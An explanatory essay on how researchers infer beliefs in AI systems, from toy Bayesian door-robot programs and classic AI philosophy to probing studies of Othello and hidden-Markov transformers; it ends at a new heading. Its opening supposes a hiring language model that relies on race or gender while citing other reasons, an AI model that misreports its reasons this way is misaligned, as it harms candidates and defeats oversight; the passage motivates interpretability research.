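# Reading a model's beliefs from its internals and inferring them from its behaviour

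## What it means to say a machine believes something

In the broadest sense, an AI system has a belief when it is in a state of taking something to be true and that state guides what it does. Researchers look for such states either by searching inside the system for a part that represents the fact in question or by inferring them from what the system says and does. Much of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the motive is often practical. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. It could be relying on race or gender while citing other reasons, and they see no good way to catch this without looking inside the model.

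A household robot is a simpler case. Suppose a member of the family it lives with falls ill, and someone asks whether the robot has learned this. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated this situation. One resident stays home sick for ten days, and that person's things turn up in new places. For example, a glass is now more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. The robot isn't told about the illness. It has to find objects, searching at most three rooms per question. One version follows a short written rule called "last-seen". For each object, it keeps a list of the rooms where it has seen that object, newest first, and searches them in that order. Other versions use a language model that writes notes about the household every night and reads them the next day.

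The lists and notes are easy to inspect because they are plain text. The last-seen lists contain rooms and nothing about people. A week after the resident recovered, Wang and Srivastava counted 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. Twelve mentioned a person being home, which is also true on healthy days, and none mentioned sickness.

The robot's behaviour might suggest something else. When the same resident fell ill again, the last-seen robot coped better. On the first day of the first illness, its rate of picking the right room at the first try had dropped by 59 points for the objects that changed rooms; on the first day of the second illness it dropped by 31. Someone who saw only the searches could conclude that the robot remembered what happens when this person is sick. Wang and Srivastava then replayed the run with every sighting from the first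 illness deleted, and the advantage disappeared. It had come from old entries in the room lists. (The comparison covers only three households, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.)

Other researchers choose to infer a machine's beliefs from its behaviour. *HUMEMBR* (2026) includes a benchmark, PersonEQA, that tests a robot by asking it questions about people's behaviour and recurring routines.

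### Belief and its neighbours

Philosophers mostly use "belief" for the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives mundane examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. Believing these things takes no reflection, and most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given moment. The content of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" give the same belief. Hopes and desires also have propositions as their contents. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) distinguishes belief from these attitudes by its role in action, since someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true.

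A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. It is usually defined by a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. For someone whose credence that it is open is *p*, the ticket is worth an average of *p* × $1 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = *p* dollars, which is the most they should pay for it. If they think "open" is three times as likely as "closed", then *p* = 3(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.75 and the ticket is worth 75 cents. However, a higher credence does not always bring outright belief. A person with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose without believing outright that it will, yet believe outright that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is lower.

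A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. The encyclopedia's example comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Certain marine bacteria contain magnets that line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so a bacterium that swims along its magnet moves away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to it. Dretske counted the magnet as part of a representational system but did not think the bacterium had beliefs, which in his view require a whole network of such systems, acquired partly by learning. A representation must also be capable of error. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee, the response to the bee is a mistake only if the state has the function of detecting flies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy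 of Language Models*, explain that in many theories this function comes from the state's history, through evolution in the frog's case and training in a neural network's.

An internal model, or world model, is a set of representations that mirrors how part of the world is arranged or changes. It is like a map, on which moving a mountain north changes its distance from everything else at once. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a robot such a model. Their humanoid explores a kitchen, and GPT Astra, an OpenAI model that handles images as well as text, turns the recorded data into a three-dimensional replica of the room. The robot's navigation software then follows routes through the replica. The last-seen lists are a much poorer model because they record where objects have been but leave out the people who move them.

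A machine can store a record without believing its content. The robot in *CarryOn* (2026) keeps one text file per user, with entries for habits, preferences, possessions and standing prohibitions. Its software copies these files into the planner's input at every request, so revising an entry changes the next plan. An entry used this way does at least part of what a belief does. The same entry in a backup folder that no program ever opens would only be a record. Beliefs can also exist without records of their own. Someone who thinks there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, but surely does not store a separate sentence for each.

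A program can print a true statement without believing it. A one-line program that prints "Water is H2O" is right every time, but nothing in it amounts to a belief. Language models are harder to judge. A model may print a sentence because its training text often repeated it, or because some internal state tracks whether the sentence is true, and the output looks the same in both cases.

Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief, and although philosophers have amended that definition since Edmund Gettier criticised it in 1963, they continue to require the belief to be true. A robot that still expects the glass to be in the bedroom after the resident recovers may have a belief about the glass, but it does not know where the glass is. Knowing how to do something, by contrast, may involve no belief at all. Huh and colleagues' robot opens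 a drawer by hooking the handle and walking backwards, and that skill need not involve any belief about drawers.

### What the internals are

In a written program, a person has chosen the instructions and named the variables they work on. The computer carries out the instructions in order; each one reads some values, computes something from them and stores the result. In the last-seen rule, the variable for the glass might hold "bedroom, kitchen". When someone asks for the glass, the program takes the first entry, sends the robot to the bedroom and checks whether the glass is there. If it isn't, the program sends the robot to the kitchen. After each room it updates its lists. The program's internals are its instructions and the current value of every variable, and anyone who stops the program halfway can print them out.

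A language model is a neural network that turns text into more text by arithmetic. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to the tokens that matter in context. A small network then reworks each list separately. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example prompt, "New Orleans is in", the last layer's list for "in" has to contain all the information from the phrase that the prediction uses, because the prediction depends on that list alone. From it the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(next token | all tokens so far). "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The software picks a likely token, adds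 it to the text and repeats the computation.

The weights are the numbers that determine how all this mixing and reworking goes, and they are set by training. In the first phase, an optimisation procedure shows the model a vast amount of text and, after each prediction, nudges the weights so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Later phases adjust the weights further, towards conversation and answers that people rate highly. After that the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, and they differ from input to input. Weights and activations are the internals of a trained network, and nobody has labelled any of them.

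Since the weights stay fixed, every new conversation starts from the same state. A robot that runs on such a model can keep what it learns about a family only in files outside the model, which other software feeds back to it as text. In Wang and Srivastava's robots, the facts about the household are stored in readable notes and sighting lists, but they are interpreted inside Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with about 27 billion weights. General knowledge is also in the model. When Wang and Srivastava told one version the day before the resident fell ill that the resident would be sick, it predicted where that person's belongings would go before it had seen any of them move. In seven of eight runs, a later nightly update dropped the cause from the notes.

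### White-box and black-box evidence

White-box evidence comes from a system's code (including the values its variables take as it runs), its weights or its activations. Black-box evidence comes only from the system's inputs and outputs.

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text token by token like any other output, so it belongs with the black-box evidence. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct, and others in which models did better after training on nonsensical steps. The robot's notes are a borderline case because they are output of the language model but also part of the stored state of the robot as a whole. Whether they count as internal evidence therefore depends on whether a claim about belief concerns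 the language model or the robot.

Researchers can have different degrees of access to a model. With text only, a researcher can ask questions, rephrase them and repeat them. This evidence is noisy. When Wang and Srivastava ran identical prompts twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness, the success rate still differed by 1.9 points on average. With output probabilities, the researcher can also see how likely the next most probable output was. These probabilities are not credences, because they apply to words after a particular phrasing, such as "Louisiana", rather than to propositions. How to derive confidence in a proposition from them is an open problem. With activations, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the numbers inside the model. With the weights as well, the researcher can run the model at will, change any part of it and see how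 the output changes. With the training data, the researcher can check whether the model could have memorised an answer.

The level of access researchers have depends on the model. Wang and Srivastava ran Qwen on their own server, where they could inspect its weights. OpenAI does not publish Astra's weights, so Huh and colleagues, who use Astra to steer their robot, can study it only through its outputs. Even researchers with full access may not understand how a model works. Herrmann and Levinstein describe access to the individual numbers in a language model as perfect, but the algorithms those numbers implement as opaque.

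### Three accounts of belief

What counts as evidence that a machine believes something depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the study of internals should itself be grounded in behaviour. Three accounts dominate the older debate.

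On the representational account, believing that the resident is ill means having an internal representation with that content, available for drawing inferences and deciding what to do. Jerry Fodor held that such representations are sentences in an inner language, while others compare them to maps.

On the dispositional account, believing that the resident is ill means tending to say yes when asked whether they are ill, to act as if they were, and to be surprised to find them out jogging. Most current versions also include private reactions, such as feeling surprised without showing it. The mechanism that produces these tendencies is not part of what makes them a belief.

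On the third account, interpretationism, a system believes whatever an observer would attribute to it in the best explanation of its behaviour. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on supplies, Dennett would say she believes a hurricane may be coming, because that attribution picks out a pattern in her behaviour that a purely physical description would miss. Both philosophers accept that if two incompatible sets of attributions explain the behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

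## Reading beliefs in a program that someone wrote

A belief is easiest to find in a short program whose source code is available. Suppose a robot stands in front of a door and has to decide whether to drive through. Its only evidence comes from a sensor that reports "open" or "closed" once a second and is sometimes wrong.

Program A keeps a credence that the door is open in a variable that its programmer named `p_open`. The programmer started the variable at 0.5, assumed that the sensor gives the right report 80% of the time, and let the robot go once the credence passes 0.9. In something close to the programming language Python, the whole program is:

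```
p_open = 0.5
for reading in sensor:
    if reading == "open":
        p_open = 0.8*p_open / (0.8*p_open + 0.2*(1 - p_open))
    else:
        p_open = 0.2*p_open / (0.2*p_open + 0.8*(1 - p_open))
    if p_open > 0.9: go()
    else: wait()
```

The two long fractions are Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. After an "open" reading, the top of the fraction is the probability that the door is open and the sensor reports it correctly. The bottom adds the probability that the door is closed and the sensor reports "open" by mistake. The first "open" reading therefore gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The second gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941, which is above 0.9, so the robot goes. A "closed" reading exactly cancels an "open" one, so the credence depends only on how many more "open" readings than "closed" ones there have been.

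Program B has the same lines with different numbers. Its programmer assumed that the sensor is right only 70% of the time, and set the threshold at 0.8.

| Lead of "open" readings | Credence in A | Credence in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | wait |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | wait |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.845 | go |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.927 | go |

Program C uses a table with one row for every sequence of one to twenty readings, and each row contains the word "go" or "wait". That makes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 rows. The program records the readings as they come in, finds the matching row and follows it, without doing any arithmetic. Its programmer could have filled in the table by running program A on every sequence and copying down the output, and program B would have produced the same table.

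The three programs give the same output for every sequence of up to twenty readings when run on a test bench, with the wheels off the floor so that readings keep coming after a "go".

### What the source code adds

Someone who watches the robot can work out that it goes when "open" readings lead by two, but not how confident it is. A credence of 0.941 with a cautious threshold fits everything they have seen, and so does a credence of 0.845 with a bolder one. Dennett and Davidson would allow that in a tie like this there may be no fact about what the robot believes. The source code distinguishes A from B, because anyone who has it can print the two numbers.

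The thresholds also carry information about what the programmers cared about. If a robot should go whenever its expected gain exceeds its expected loss, a threshold of 0.9 makes sense when a crash costs nine times as much as getting through is worth. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense when it costs four times as much. B's programmer therefore thought less of the sensor and also minded crashes less, and the two differences cancel out in the robot's behaviour. (How much behaviour leaves open in this way is the subject of several theorems.)

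The hidden difference matters when the rules or the sensor change. If a safety officer decides that no robot may go when its credence is below 0.9, program A behaves as before, but program B now waits for a lead of three. If the sensor gets dirty and is right only 60% of the time, an engineer can replace 0.8 with 0.6 and 0.2 with 0.4 in program A's two update lines, and the robot then waits for a lead of six. To get the same result from program C, the engineer would have to change 564,147 rows from "go" to "wait".

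Source code also shows what will happen in cases that nobody has tested. Program C has no row for a twenty-first reading. Program A has a subtler problem, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about sixteen digits. After thirty "open" readings in a row, `p_open` has rounded to exactly 1, and Bayes' rule can't change a credence of 1. The robot would keep trying to drive through even if the next thousand readings were "closed". Program B's credence climbs more slowly and is still below 1 after those thirty readings, so twenty-nine "closed" readings would make the robot wait again.

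It is harder to say whether program C has any belief about the door. Over sequences of up to twenty readings, `p_open` in program A takes only 41 values (ignoring rounding), one for each possible lead. Two histories that support "open" equally well leave program A in the same state, but in program C they correspond to separate rows, and nothing in the program connects those rows except the word they share.

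The philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table, one that could hold a conversation, to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, replies that people who find the table obviously stupid are looking at the lookup routine when they should be looking at the whole table. Software could produce a table like this by applying transformation rules to an ordinary program, with no person inventing the answers. The table would then be an "optimized" version of that program, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original.

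His argument works for program C up to a point. If program A believes that the door is open when it outputs "go", it would be odd to deny that a table compiled from A believes it too. But program B compiles to the same table, which can't have inherited a credence of 0.941 from one program and 0.845 from the other. At most, it inherits what they share, which is being confident enough to go. Anyone who attributes a more precise credence to the table has to say that two identical tables differ in their credences because they were compiled from different programs.

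### When a variable counts as a belief

We can read `p_open` as program A's credence that the door is open because evidence about the door updates the variable, the variable drives the decision, and no other part of the program does the same job. The variable is a representation because it is linked to both evidence and action, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also ties representation to both.

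An engineer can check the links in a written program directly. They pause program A after two "open" readings, just before it decides, and change `p_open` from 0.941 to 0.1. The robot then waits for four more "open" readings before it goes.

The link to evidence can fail without any change to the code. If a technician plugs the battery gauge into the socket meant for the door sensor, the program receives "open" whenever the battery is well charged. The variable still changes and the robot still acts on it, but the number now reflects the battery's charge. To read a belief about the door from the code, one therefore has to know which sensor is plugged in.

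The link to action fails if the program computes `p_open` correctly but only displays it on a screen, while another line of code counts the readings and sends the robot through once "open" readings outnumber "closed" ones by two. The screen shows 0.941 whenever the robot sets off, so an observer would find a perfect correlation between the number and the behaviour, but deleting the variable would not change where the robot goes.

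The third condition fails if the decision line is changed to "go if `p_open` is above 0.9 or the lead is at least two". The variable then tracks the door and can send the robot through, but so can the counter. If the engineer sets `p_open` to 0.1, the robot still goes if the lead is at least two. Reading either one gives the right answer as long as they agree. But if one of them develops a fault, someone who looked only at `p_open` could report that the robot thinks the door is closed while the robot is driving towards it.

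None of these checks uses the variable's name. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a 1976 critique of AI research, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against treating a name as evidence of what code does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. He recommended renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

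Some programs have no identifiable meaning without their symbol names. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* discusses McDermott's example of a program that was supposed to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol named HAPPINESS to one named STATE-OF-MIND. With the names replaced by codes, the program contains only something like G1071(G1072, G1073), and nothing in it connects those codes to happiness or states of mind.

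Program A does better. If `p_open` is renamed G0034, the program still has a number that rises with one kind of signal, falls with another, and starts the wheels when it passes 0.9. Someone who follows the cable to a sensor on the door frame can work out most of what the number is about. But the code doesn't determine whether G0034 stands for "the door is open" or "the gap is wide enough for the robot", which differ when the door is open but a chair blocks the doorway.

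The warning about programmers' names also applies to the labels researchers give to features, which are patterns in a language model's activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cautions that being able to label a feature "coffee" doesn't show that the label captures what the feature does in the model's computation.

Because `p_open` passes all three checks, it is the program's estimate of whether the door is open. Whether such an isolated estimate counts as a belief depends on the theory of belief. Dretske held that bacteria have no beliefs because they lack a network of learned representations, so he would presumably say the same of program A.

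### Beliefs as stored sentences

Much early AI research assumed that an intelligent program would contain its beliefs in a form people could read. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, called this assumption the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any mechanical intelligent process will contain structures that outside observers naturally read as propositions expressing what the process knows. It also holds that these structures "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

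His example is a process that seems to know that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. For example, it answers questions about their likely habitat sensibly and makes reasonable assumptions about why they died out. According to the hypothesis, the best explanation of how the process works will identify an ingredient that stands for the fact that dinosaurs were warm-blooded and that led to the sensible answers. Requiring the ingredient to have a causal role rules out a variable that is only displayed on a screen, and requiring that role to be "essential" rules out at least some cases in which another part would have produced the same answers anyway.

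Smith uses "formal" to mean that the machinery responds to the shape of a structure and not to what it stands for. A LISP interpreter, the software that runs programs in the language LISP, adds 2 and 3 without representing that the numeral 2 denotes the number two. Similarly, the processor multiplies 0.8 by `p_open` in the same way whether the number is about the door or tomorrow's rain. If anything has the belief about the door, it is the whole robot.

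One of the systems he cites, Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (TMS) from the late 1970s, shows how people inspected a program's beliefs at the time. A TMS kept a record (a "node") for each statement that a problem-solving program might accept. Each node could have justifications, which could require the system to accept some statements and not accept others. In a robot, a justification for "the door is open" might require the system to accept "the sensor reports open" and not accept "the sensor is faulty". The system marked a node "in" if at least one of its justifications held and "out" if none did.

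An engineer could print the "in" nodes to see everything the program currently accepted, then trace any one of them back through its justifications to see why. If the engineer then added "the sensor is faulty", the TMS marked "the door is open" as "out", along with any conclusion that depended on it alone. The recorded reasons therefore explained the program's conclusions to the user and also, as Smith points out, played a causal role in its inferences. Program A keeps no such record. Its `p_open` is 0.941 after two "open" readings, and also after eleven "open" readings and nine "closed" ones, and nothing in the program shows which sequence occurred.

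Even in such a system, some of the program's assumptions are not written anywhere. Program A, for example, treats the door as if it never moves. If fifteen "closed" readings come in and then someone opens the door, the robot will wait for seventeen "open" readings before it goes. No variable or comment in the code states that doors stay put. The program assumes it because no line gives old readings less weight. Similarly, Daniel Dennett's chess program tended to bring its queen out early, although none of its code mentioned doing so.

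Smith had seen this in his own work. He got a version of his programming language 3-LISP running within a few weeks, then spent the rest of the year working out in plain English why it was built the way it was. He concluded that the principles that make a program coherent are often not encoded in it. A search for explicit structures would miss those principles.

He distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing necessarily involves representations, from a weak one, that one can build something that knows by using representations. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one. He adopted the hypothesis for his dissertation only because he thought it deserved attention.

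### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that people could reasonably ascribe beliefs to machines that contain no sentences. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he calls such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

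McCarthy's smallest example is a thermostat. It turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribes no others to it, not even a belief about whether the heating is on. The thermostat doesn't understand the concept "too cold", since those words are part of our description of it. McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to be provocative.

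Ascribing beliefs becomes more useful when something breaks. The upstairs of McCarthy's house was once too hot, and he considered two explanations: the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Both were wrong. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Talking about beliefs gave him a short list of things to check, but he had to check them to find out what had happened.

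McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when its complete code is available. The code alone isn't enough to determine what state the program is in at a given moment, and simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. It can also be quicker to identify a fault as a false belief first, and then examine the details only enough to see how the program stores that belief and what caused it.

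McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever has to fix it. This seems to conflict with the requirement that a belief drive what the system does. Similarly, if the cable to the robot's wheels is cut, `p_open` no longer affects how the robot moves. It is sensible to read the requirement as applying to the robot in working order. McCarthy gives a similar justification when he says we are entitled to distinguish a broken control system from a mere collection of parts.

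To make this more exact, he introduces a predicate B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He then lists criteria for choosing B. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as observations come in and be as consistent as possible. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Other things being equal, a choice that ascribes fewer beliefs is better, which is why we ascribe none to a stone.

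By McCarthy's standards, it is reasonable to say that all three door programs believe the door is open whenever "open" readings lead by two. That includes program C, since he doesn't require the machine to contain the sentences it believes. But his criteria don't determine whether the credence behind a "go" is 0.941 or 0.845. He expected such ties to be rare, and compared finding the right beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. The door robot is like a very short message because it has only one thing to decide and two possible outputs, so its behaviour offers few ways to rule out a wrong solution.

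Ties would be more awkward in a program that stores its beliefs as sentences, the kind of AI McCarthy had proposed in 1959. He hoped that his criteria would pick out the stored sentences as the program's beliefs. He conceded that it would be embarrassing if they favoured an entirely different set, and he offered no proof that this can't happen.

### Knowledge without stored sentences

*Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) proposes defining a machine's knowledge by how its internal state relates to the state of its environment. Under this definition, a machine in a given internal state knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the world in which the machine could be in that internal state. According to Rosenschein, researchers had been assuming that a machine knows a fact only if its state encodes the fact as a sentence or encodes other sentences from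 which the fact follows. His definition requires neither stored sentences nor a judgement about which ascription is best.

A simple circuit might have a switch that closes only when a door is fully open. Whenever the switch is closed, the circuit knows, by this definition, that the door is open, although it contains nothing resembling the sentence "the door is open". Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, applied the definition to whole machines, starting from individual logic gates. They treated the components as agents that pass information to one another, and introduced Rex, a language for building machines whose knowledge the designer can prove. The definition also satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge in which whatever is known is true and anything that knows a fact also knows that it knows it.

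The door sensor can be wrong any number of times in a row, so every value of `p_open` is compatible with a closed door. Program A therefore never knows that the door is open, however many "open" readings it gets. It does know how many more "open" readings than "closed" ones it has had. Program C has no variable for the door, but it knows more about the readings than Program A because it keeps the whole sequence. For example, it can be in a state that occurs only if the third reading was "closed".

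Certainty is a high standard for a robot with a cheap sensor, so we can instead ask how probable it is that the door is open, given the machine's state. Suppose the sensor really is right 80% of the time, its errors are independent and half of all doors are open. Then the door is open on 94.1% of the occasions when "open" readings lead by two. This figure is the same for all three programs because it depends on the sensor and the doors, not on what the programmers assumed. It matches `p_open` in program A, but in program B the variable is 0.845, so the program is less confident than its evidence warrants. An engineer can discover this only by comparing the number in the code with a record of real doors.

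## Trained networks small enough to check

In the door robot's code, anyone can find the line that computes the credence, but nobody has labelled the numbers inside a trained network. Researchers can simplify the problem by training a small network on an artificial task, such as continuing a board game. They don't know in advance what the network will compute, but they know the true state of the game after every move. This gives them a ground truth, an independent record of the right answers, which nobody has for most of what a chatbot might believe. If a probe indicates a black disc on square E6, researchers can replay the game with ordinary code to check.

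### An Othello board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc has to trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. To work out which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times during the game.

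Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, such as F5 D6 C3. They didn't give it the rules, show it the board or tell it which squares are next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

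They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each option and picks the option with the highest sum, was wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7% at the best layer.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might contain only the list of moves, and that a probe this powerful might have learned the rules of Othello well enough to reconstruct the board from those moves. When Li and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network, it was wrong on at least 25% of squares, so training had made the board easier to recover. But this doesn't show that the network uses the information.

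To find out, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its computation. They took the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Memorised sequences can't easily explain the result on those boards, since no game in the training data could have led to them.

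### Why "mine or yours" worked

Because the linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The earlier probes had been trained to detect the disc's colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, while one for "black", "white" or "empty" reached about 75%.

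The choice matters because a linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign. Suppose a linear probe computes the score *am* + *bt* + *k* and reports "black" when the score is positive. For black discs, *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be positive, and adding these gives *k* > 0. For white discs, *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k* must both be negative, which gives *k* < 0. No values of *a*, *b* and *k* satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour because it can, in effect, multiply *m* by *t*.

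"Mine or yours" is also all the network needs, since the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02.

However, the network doesn't rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network had often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the board representation in endgames still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average. The board representation therefore guides the moves, but another part of the network can do some of the same job, as the counter could in one version of the door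 program.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. It is less clear how much this shows about understanding. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the original result as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses its representation of the board, but points out that a system can reason well with one model and still be unable to acquire another.

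### Credences about a hidden machine

The moves of an Othello game settle what is on the board, so a network that tracks it perfectly has nothing to be unsure about. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, chose a task in which even a perfect observer stays uncertain. (A transformer is the kind of network used in most language models.)

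Their training data came from a hidden Markov process, a machine that moves at random between states an observer can't see. This one, Mess3, has three states. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. Then it prints a letter. State 1 prints A with probability 0.85, and B or C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 prints B with probability 0.85 and state 3 prints C with probability 0.85, and each prints its other two letters with probability 0.075 each.

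An ideal observer knows all these probabilities and has to infer the current state from the letters. They start with a credence of 1/3 in each state. After an A, their credences are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the next letter is B. The observer first allows for the chance that the machine has moved, which gives 0.7725, 0.11375 and 0.11375. They multiply these by each state's probability of printing B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Their credences are now 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. If the second letter had been another A, they would have been 97.5% sure of state 1.

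In general, if η is the list of credences and T(x) is a table of the probabilities of going from each state to each other state while printing the letter x, the new credences after the letter x are ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries. Three credences that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

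Shai and colleagues could therefore compute the pattern before they looked inside the network. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, then searched for the weighted sums of its 64 final-layer activations that best reproduced the observer's credences. The same fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of 0.0004 (a typical error of roughly 0.02). Fitting 64 activations can produce patterns that aren't there, so they also fitted the sums on 20% of the sequences and tested them on the rest, where the fit was about as good. When they shuffled which credences went with which sequence, the pattern collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

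Mess3 is a fairly easy test, because an observer's credences about the state can be worked out from their probabilities for the next letter. Any network that predicts well has to contain that information. Shai and colleagues' other process is more informative. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. After the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But an observer still has to remember the first bit, because the third depends on it.

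The network did represent such cases differently. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between its internal representations with the distances between the ideal observer's credences, and the two agreed with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95. For distances between next-bit probabilities, R² was only 0.31. However, the full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations from all layers.

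These results show that the network contains the credences, but they don't show that it uses them. Shai and colleagues did not test whether it updates them even roughly as the ideal observer does. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), by some of the same researchers, proposes how attention could carry out the updates. The ideal observer takes one letter at a time, while attention handles all the earlier letters at once, so the network approximates the update by combining their effects in parallel.

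Another problem is that the number of possible combinations grows quickly when there is more than one thing to be unsure about. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent hidden processes at once and merged their outputs into single tokens, with nothing to show that a token had five parts. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only ten. If the network tracks combinations, 95% of the variation in its activations should fit into 135 dimensions, compared with ten if it tracks the processes separately. The measured number was 11. Even when noise linked the processes, so that separate tracking lost information, the networks learned separate tracking first and added dimensions only later in training.

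Such patterns are harder to find when nobody knows what process generated the data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search through a large pretrained language model in which only one candidate was supported by both prediction and intervention.

### A network that plans

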